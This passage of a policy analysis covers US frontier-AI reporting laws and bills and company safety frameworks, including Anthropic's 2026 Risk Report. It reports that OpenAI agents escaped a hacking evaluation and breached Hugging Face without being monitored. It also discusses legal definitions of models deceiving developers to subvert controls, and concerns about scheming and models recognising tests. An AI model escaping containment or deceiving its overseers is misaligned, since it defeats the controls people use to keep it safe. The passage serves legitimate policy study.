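Confidential reports to an agency should still raise the objection less than published ones. A company that files confidentially does not have to speak to its customers, under its own name, about a subject the government chose. The government can also defend the requirement more easily, because it needs the information to do its job and shares it no further than necessary. Regulators routinely collect unpublished data from drug makers and banks on this basis.

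What companies must report probably matters as much as who reads it. The number of operations in a training run is a fact, and so is the share of a company's code that its models wrote, if the law defines how to count it. A forecast of when the company will reach AGI is an opinion about a controversial question. The forecasts that Palisade Research wanted BIS to collect would therefore be among the easier parts of a federal report to challenge, although they might be the most interesting.

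Keeping the filings secret also carries a risk for companies. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that an administration could use loosely defined powers over AI to punish a company it considers "too woke", though the piece is not about reporting duties. An official with that aim would find confidential filings useful, and outsiders who could not see them would have trouble noticing the abuse. Publishing the filings protects companies against such selective treatment but worsens the compelled-speech problem.

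People who dislike regulation can still support disclosure. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. His institute generally favours free markets, which suggests that published frameworks have support beyond the people most worried about AI.

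### California's first year

Of the three states, only California has much of a record, and it started slowly. When Mondaq's guide appeared, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving companies contact details to use in the meantime. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge how well the law worked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

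The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation that same month, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring protections at that level against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI disagreed, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that those protections were needed only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute was over the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. A law that enforces companies' own promises has this weakness, and so would a progress report that used each company's own definitions.

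A bigger test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the breach. This is probably because most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires that somebody be hurt or that a catastrophe happen. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury.

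One part of the definition does not require physical harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A hacking test is arguably not designed to elicit deception of the developer, so agents that escaped from one could still count. But someone would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the episode raised the risk of a disaster on the law's scale, so a company could easily conclude that it had nothing to report.

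Wiener told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed his earlier and stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill required outside audits, which Wiener left out of SB 53 and thinks could return under the next governor. A broader definition of an incident would have addressed the Hugging Face case more directly, since an annual audit might have come months after the breach. OpenAI may also have reported the breach to California in its quarterly summary, if it assessed the breach as a risk of internal use. The public cannot tell because the summaries are confidential.

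California seems to accept that the law needs more work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence, and government bodies verifying their claims. The report recommends stronger evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and preparation for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Its writers know the subject well, but one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

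On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Ongoing oversight could finally let officials question what companies send them, which is badly needed for the quarterly summaries.

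The first official accounts of how SB 53 is working are due from 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general on whistleblowers' reports, but each must aggregate its information and remove names. Because the law covers so few companies, the accounts may contain little information. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must advise on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered.

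## Two federal bills: the FRONTIER Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Two bills in Congress would require some of this reporting at the federal level. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It borrows heavily from California's SB 53 and adds licensed outside assessors and a federal power to suspend dangerous models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would direct the Energy Department to test advanced systems and allow the department to demand their code and weights. Neither bill is law, and neither would require a company to report how close it is to AGI.

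### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up by committee. They put the rules for the most powerful models in the FRONTIER Act.

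The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model and classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

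This narrows a gap in California's law, which tests only revenue. Under the federal bill, a laboratory that spent $2 billion over three years would become a large developer once its sales in that period passed $50 million. A laboratory that sold nothing would still not qualify. A test based on spending alone would cover companies that plan to reach AGI before selling anything, which the government would particularly want to hear from.

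### The reporting calendar

Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large developers would have four further duties, and very large ones would also need an independent verification organization to assess them.

| Report | Who owes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
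| Incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours | Law enforcement |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year; reasons for a material change within 30 days | The public |
| Compliance audit | Large developers, through an outside auditor | Every year | Redacted version to the public, the Under Secretary and attorneys general |
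| Registration | Large developers | Every year, and when ownership or other details change | Under Secretary, who publishes a list |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Under Secretary, in confidence |
| Independent assessment | Very large developers, through a licensed organization | At least every six months | Under Secretary and the developer; redacted version to the public |

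Several of these duties, including the quarterly summary of internal risks, repair weaknesses in the California versions. California lets a company set a different schedule by notifying the state, whereas the federal official would have to agree. California asks only for a summary of "any assessment", while the federal wording requires a summary of "an assessment" at least every three months, which seems to mean that the company must carry one out. The Under Secretary would also have to review every summary, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them.

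The incident rules are also stricter. The June draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, while the July bill gives them 72 hours from when they have enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has happened. This standard is clearer than California's undefined "discover", although the 24-hour rule still uses that word. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, including "loss of control" of a model. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach, but the federal bill probably would have, because its exception for evaluations applies only to models that deceive their developer.

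The bill does not say what a developer should do to prevent such an escape. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models after the breach, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

For the largest companies, the independent assessment is the most demanding item. The assessor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and the assessment would cover internal use as well as released models. If the assessor filed its report on 1 March, the company would have until 15 March to tell the assessor how it was fixing any problems, and the assessor would have a week to judge whether the fixes were adequate. By 31 March the company would have to send the Under Secretary its own post-assessment report, including the assessor's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the assessment.

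If the assessor later decided that its favourable finding no longer held, perhaps because a model had developed new capabilities, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report. No state law has anything as quick. But this requirement depends on the assessor noticing the change, and it is also unclear whether outside assessors can do this work. Under the bill's definition of an acceptable level of mitigation, they would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

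Large developers would have a year after the bill's enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Independent assessments would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organization able to take on a client. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the first assessment might not come until 2029.

### Penalties, and the reports a company could falsify

A company that broke the reporting rules could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A quarterly summary that was 90 days late could therefore cost $90 million. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day.

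The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The bill's heaviest penalties are for disobeying these orders. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

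The rules against lying have more gaps. Section 4(e) forbids a company to make knowingly inaccurate or misleading statements, but only in a transparency report. Under later clauses, a company would pay the $10,000 daily fine for false information in its registration, and a very large developer could pay up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission in its post-assessment report. The bill also forbids assessors to knowingly misrepresent anything material, but it sets no fine, so the likely punishment would be the loss of their licence.

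That leaves the quarterly summaries and the incident reports without a ban of their own. A general federal statute still makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. But the government would have to prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a misleading summary would be hard to prosecute.

Section 4(e) already excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, which weakens the argument for leaving these documents out. That argument is that a company might write more frankly about an incident it had understood for only three days if a wrong guess carried no penalty. Adding one line would extend section 4(e) to every report in section 4. It is most important to cover the confidential summaries, because outsiders will never see them and cannot point out the errors.

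### Thresholds that can only go up

At least every two years, the Under Secretary would review the coverage thresholds, including the 10^26 figure and the revenue and spending amounts. The Under Secretary could raise them by regulation, but the U.S. House bill does not authorize lowering them.

The restriction is hard to reconcile with the instructions that follow it. The Under Secretary is to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. But better algorithms are a reason to lower a computing threshold. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations today, and by 2029 a developer can train an equally capable one with 5 × 10^25. The later model would be just as dangerous but would fall outside the law. Its developer might still be a frontier developer because of its other models, but it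 would not have to produce a transparency report for this one, or an incident report if it lost control of the model.

The sponsors had reasons to guard against a threshold that is too low. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross 10^26 with models that are no longer near the frontier, and a fixed threshold would burden them for little benefit. Companies also fear an agency that can extend its own reach. Congress could address that fear by requiring congressional approval for any reduction. As the bill is written, lowering the threshold would take a new act of Congress, and Congress has not yet passed the bill itself.

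### The office that would read the reports

The June draft gave this job to CAISI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the bill would have established the centre in statute, let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, and authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. That is almost seven times its 2026 funding and more than IFP's estimate of what its existing tasks require. CAISI would also have received companies' incident reports and licensed the assessors.

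The July bill sends the reports to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary would appoint, and does not mention CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the only basis for the post is a single line in the definitions. Within 180 days of enactment, this official would have to write the rules for safety frameworks, set up licensing for assessors, decide which changes to a model count as substantial, and open confidential channels for incident reports and risk summaries. The bill authorizes no money for this work. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registration.

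The change probably happened because the draft was divided among committees. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department, under a different under secretary, the one who handles standards. If both bills passed, the reports could go to one office while most of the people able to understand them worked in another. Trahan has since proposed an Office of AI Security within the department, which would at least give the new official an organization to run.

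### Whether a company would have to report its progress

The FRONTIER Act does not require annual progress reports. Even in a year with no releases or incidents, a very large developer and its assessors would send the Under Secretary at least ten documents: four summaries of internal risk, two assessments, two post-assessment reports, an audit and a registration. All of them concern catastrophic risk, compliance or ownership. If a company's model suddenly became able to do a week of engineering in an afternoon, the company would have to mention this only if it bore on one of those subjects.

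The June draft would have directed CAISI to "monitor AI progress", but it would not have required companies to supply the information or make any forecasts. Its plans for forecasting jobs were more ambitious. The Labor Department would have published yearly employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, looking two, four and eight years ahead, and kept a public archive showing how accurate they had been.

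One clause in the July bill might allow a progress report without another law. The post-assessment report must include any "additional information" that the Under Secretary requires by regulation. An Under Secretary could use this clause to ask the largest developers, twice a year, how much of their research was done by AI or what they expected their next model to do. A company might challenge such a rule in court as unrelated to the assessment. A question about AI's share of research would be easier to defend than one asking for a forecast of AGI, because that share affects how well people can oversee a model's development.

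A separate House bill, introduced on 25 June 2026, is narrower. It would require developers to report security breaches, safety incidents and their models' dangerous capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS. Reporting capabilities is closer to a progress report than reporting accidents is, because a company may have to do it even when nothing has gone wrong. But a model may become much better at research without becoming dangerous in any way that the company recognizes.

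Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act comes closest. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that companies would have to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. The term covers AI systems that contribute to their own successors with "little human involvement". Whether a company had to disclose its work would depend largely on the meaning of "little". If people still choose the research questions while AI systems write the code and run the experiments, the company could say that human involvement remains substantial and that it has nothing to disclose. Requiring companies to report regularly how work is divided between people and AI systems, whatever the division, would avoid that argument.

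### The Senate bill and the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), relies on testing. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an evaluation programme, in which developers of advanced systems would have to take part. On request, they would have to hand over whatever the programme needed, which might include a system's code, training data, weights, and details of its training and architecture. A company that did not comply could not release its system.

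This is less than a licence, because the company would have to cooperate with the tests but not to pass them, so it could lawfully release a system that had done badly. The penalty for refusing is still severe, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. Under the FRONTIER Act, that amount is the maximum for a reporting violation.

The duty to cooperate covers a developer that has taken steps to begin a training run, so the department could ask about a model that the company planned to keep for its own use rather than release. But the bill sets no schedule for these requests, and the department might never ask about a model it did not know existed. With regular notices like those the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024, the department would know when to start asking.

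The Energy Secretary, rather than the companies, would write the bill's yearly report. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and would update it at least once a year with new findings from the tests. The plan would have to cover trends in capabilities, including self-replication, scheming (behaviour meant to deceive a system's designers or operators) and the automation of AI development. It would also have to evaluate whether the tested systems might approach artificial superintelligence, which the various bills define differently. The programme would also draw up options, including nationalization, for the government if superintelligence seemed likely.

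Of the federal proposals described so far, this one addresses progress most directly. It also leaves the assessment to someone other than the companies, which have commercial reasons to exaggerate progress to investors and play it down to regulators. Officials with access to the weights could check a claim by testing the model, but tests only show what a system can do now. To say much about next year, the department would need the companies' research plans and internal forecasts. The bill's list of materials covers the systems themselves and mentions neither.

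Collecting the weights of several leading models would also create a major target for spies. The bill provides for classified testing but has no section on protecting trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has several provisions on redactions and secure handling. Evaluators could reduce the risk by working at the companies' premises, which the bill does not rule out. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

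### Whether federal law should override the states

Unlike the Senate bill, the FRONTIER Act would affect state laws, and this has caused more argument than any part of its reporting schedule.

The June draft would have placed a three-year block on state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. The block in the July version covers fewer subjects but never expires. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. These three subjects are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The word "new" might be read to spare existing laws, but Trahan's office described the three states' laws as ones Congress would federalize. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

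Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state law a "generational mistake" when the draft appeared. Roll Call (2026) quotes him as objecting that doing so would turn the floor states have built into a federal ceiling. His group bought advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use the freeze in court to get state measures struck down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

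The technology industry replies that many different state laws cost too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's economist assumed. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, not just those on frontier models. Only three states have passed major frontier-model laws, and New York and Illinois copied much of California's, so a company can already reuse most of its paperwork.

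OpenAI has tried to influence both state and federal law. Like Anthropic, it took part in negotiations over the Illinois law. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls its strategy "reverse federalism," in which states pass matching laws that become a national standard before Congress acts. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the reporter Rebecca Kern says that companies would be less resistant to a federal law based on those state laws because they helped write them. Less resistance would make such a law easier to pass, but it wouldn't show that the requirements are strong enough.

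OpenAI has also published a blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the blueprint mainly for its timing. Congress could override state laws immediately, but the blueprint relies on evaluation methods, measures of recursive self-improvement and certified assessors that do not exist yet, so for a time nothing might replace the state laws.

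The July bill has the same flaw. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would take effect on enactment, but large developers would not need a federal safety framework for another year. During that year, California might be unable to enforce the frameworks it already requires. Congress could solve this by suspending each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

Secrecy is a better argument than cost for a single federal system, because each additional agency that holds a candid account of a company's unreleased models is another place it could be stolen from. But the FRONTIER Act weakens this argument by letting any state attorney general opt in to receive the confidential summaries, so in theory 50 offices could hold copies.

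On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed a compromise she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. That answers Carson's main objection, but companies would lose most of the uniformity they wanted. It would also create disputes about which laws are stronger. A state might require faster incident reports but no independent assessments. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law was "more protective". Comparing the laws duty by duty would be more workable than comparing them as a whole.

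### Where the bills stood in December 2026

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September. Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, perhaps with the rest of the June package, most of which the Science Committee had approved in July.

Those hopes faded when Trahan began rewriting the bill. Besides its changes on state law and recursive self-improvement, her version would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verification organizations, had welcomed the July bill but asked for such a power so that the government could act before a catastrophe was imminent. By the end of November, Trahan had published only a summary of her changes, and Obernolte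 had not agreed to them.

His agreement still matters, even though Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. Senate rules generally require 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so at least four Republicans would have to help. A presidential veto is quite possible, and overriding it would take about 290 votes in the House. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from developers above 10^26 operations, and the bill failed. Trahan's version would let states keep passing such laws.

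The White House has also used powers that the FRONTIER Act might restrict. According to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the emergency orders would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule could have prevented the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic's models in June, if the department had done so because of such a risk. Companies may value this protection more than they dislike the reports.

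Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The closest Senate alternative to the FRONTIER Act is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which relies on the same kind of assessors but adds licensing. Leading Democrats have not settled who would reconcile these proposals. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI in the House, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Without a select panel, a broad bill could again be split among several committees, which seems to be how the FRONTIER Act lost its provisions on CAISI and CAISI's budget.

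Both bills will expire if they have not passed by the time the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

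## What companies report under their own safety frameworks

If Congress lets both bills expire in January, the reports that companies write under their own safety frameworks will still be the fullest accounts of progress towards AGI. State laws now make the largest developers publish and follow these frameworks, but the companies choose the thresholds, and some report far more than any law requires. Anthropic's Risk Report, first published in February 2026, comes closest to a progress report, but the company writes it for the public and its own board rather than for an agency.

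### Three thresholds for AI research automation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two tests for AI research automation, and meeting either is enough. The first is whether the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is whether Anthropic observes or expects as much AI progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two, with automation plausibly a substantial cause.

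In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

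In the July version, Anthropic also clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only kept progress at its old pace, even if progress would have slowed by half without them. It reasons that a steady trend may continue. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, but a government would still want to know that half of the progress now depended on AI.

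OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks self-improvement, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical risks. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. One way to reach "Critical" is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. A company whose pace of progress had doubled would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but remain far from OpenAI's "Critical" level.

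Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) has one threshold for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at comparable cost. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework of August 2025 covered misuse and loss of control, and relied heavily on benchmark scores. Neither Meta's framework nor xAI's had a threshold for automating AI research.

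### What the companies publish and who can change the rules

The table sets the three frameworks beside what a law could require of every company.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Statutory progress report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research automation | Models could replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles | High: like a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: for example, a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Substantial acceleration, or full automation of any team improving AI | One definition for all companies |
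| What it publishes, and when | Risk Report every three to six months; system cards; updates on safety goals | Reports on capabilities and safeguards with new models | Model cards, and framework reports with major models | Report at least once a year, with or without a release |
| Who sees the unredacted version | The board, a trust and at least 200 employees; outside reviewers in some cases | Internal safety group, executives and a board committee | Internal review bodies | The agency |
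| Who can change the rules | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Company leadership, with advice from the safety group | The company | Congress, or the agency by regulation |
| What follows a breach | Internal investigation; the board hears of serious cases, and the public may | Internal investigation and correction | No fixed penalty | Fines, and possibly prosecution for false statements |

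Differences in when companies report matter most for unreleased models. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI planned to publish its reports alongside each new model launch. Those reports may therefore leave out models that OpenAI hasn't released. Anthropic reports on a regular schedule, and its Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

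After the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model, OpenAI said it would take the results of its investigation to two internal bodies, its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee. It was more open about the wider problem, disclosing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company also admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped. New monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing costs, became mandatory for its most capable training runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

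OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May. According to OpenAI (2026), it shows how the company's practices fit California's law and the European code, while the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The new framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Keeping a separate document is prudent for a company because a regulator can then hold it to the narrower one, but the promises most relevant to AGI may be the hardest to enforce as a result.

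### Inside Anthropic's August Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the company's models as of 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the report's length as 186 pages. Anthropic organised the report by type of risk, and more than a third of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It then lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and therefore not an independent reviewer.

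Patient readers of these reports can learn a fair amount about companies' progress. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its best model at the time, and that it did not plan to release. No American law required the company to disclose this publicly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing most of the company's merged code, and that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

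Anthropic also admitted things that made it look worse. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, which are automatic filters against dangerous uses, that the company had failed to notice. It also says that models did so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot that it could have kept quiet. He cautions that this assumes the company is not leaving out the worst.

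Anthropic's public reports leave out some material. The company may redact material for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets, for public safety or for privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. In the first report, of February 2026, it withheld one appendix entirely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives a better idea of what can be left out. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, saw a version with five passages missing from the public one. It also received a private supplement with results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that research is speeding up, which is the evidence a government would most want.

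The nonprofit METR also read a private version of the August report, along with extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two groups with access to the private evidence therefore agreed about the danger but agreed less about how far the technology had come, which a progress report would have to settle.

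The public can't settle how much AI R&D at Anthropic has accelerated, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would show rivals how to go faster. That is a serious reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from an agency that can store it securely. The redactions therefore support the case for confidential reports to government.

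An agency that had only the public August report would still need to ask:

- How much faster is your research because of AI? Give a best estimate and a range, and explain the method.
- When did you finish training Model 2, how much computing did it take, and which research tasks do you give it?
- Which tests have replaced the saturated ones?
- What do you expect your next two models to be able to do, and when do you expect to cross your own threshold?
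- What do the redacted passages contain?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter written partly by a bot, quotes Anthropic's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission before its initial public offering. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research automation. In a second amendment on 10 November, less than three months after the Risk Report, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that model probably had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the system card covers only one model, while the amendment takes into account where the company's research is heading.

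This important statement about progress towards AGI appeared, oddly, in a document for investors. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can owe them damages, which could easily exceed the $1 million maximum penalty under California's law. Anthropic therefore had good legal reasons to make the disclosure promptly and word it carefully. A law requiring progress reports would need to give companies similar reasons.

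The wording also matters under Anthropic's own policy, which requires a full outside review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for AI research automation. Because the November decision rested on future models, Anthropic could argue that no existing model has triggered this requirement. It has invited outside reviewers anyway, on varying terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let the company veto or redact it, although Anthropic did neither.

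### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's other regular publication, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Most are goals for safety work rather than forecasts of what models will do, but their format would suit a progress report. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its filters for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people who find such flaws. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success.

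Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company finished comparing an automated testing system with bug bounties it ran between April and September. The company keeps the goal's original wording and target date online beside the result, so anyone can check whether it has quietly made the goal easier. If companies had to give dated forecasts of capabilities in the same way, an agency could learn within a few years whose forecasts to trust. Anthropic still chooses its own goals and judges whether it has met them, and it says the goals are not hard commitments.

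### The pledge that Anthropic removed

Anthropic's promise was stronger until February 2026. The company had said it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which could have meant pausing development. But version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed that if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it could reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means in the meantime.

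Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral promise. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it said, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

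Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic needs time to match them. The promise doesn't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which some companies are careless.

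Critics think a promise to stop would matter most in that case. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which includes the abandoned commitment to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing choices that had required sacrifices from the company, such as delaying Mythos and supporting SB 53. Thezvi accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks circumstances sometimes forced those choices.

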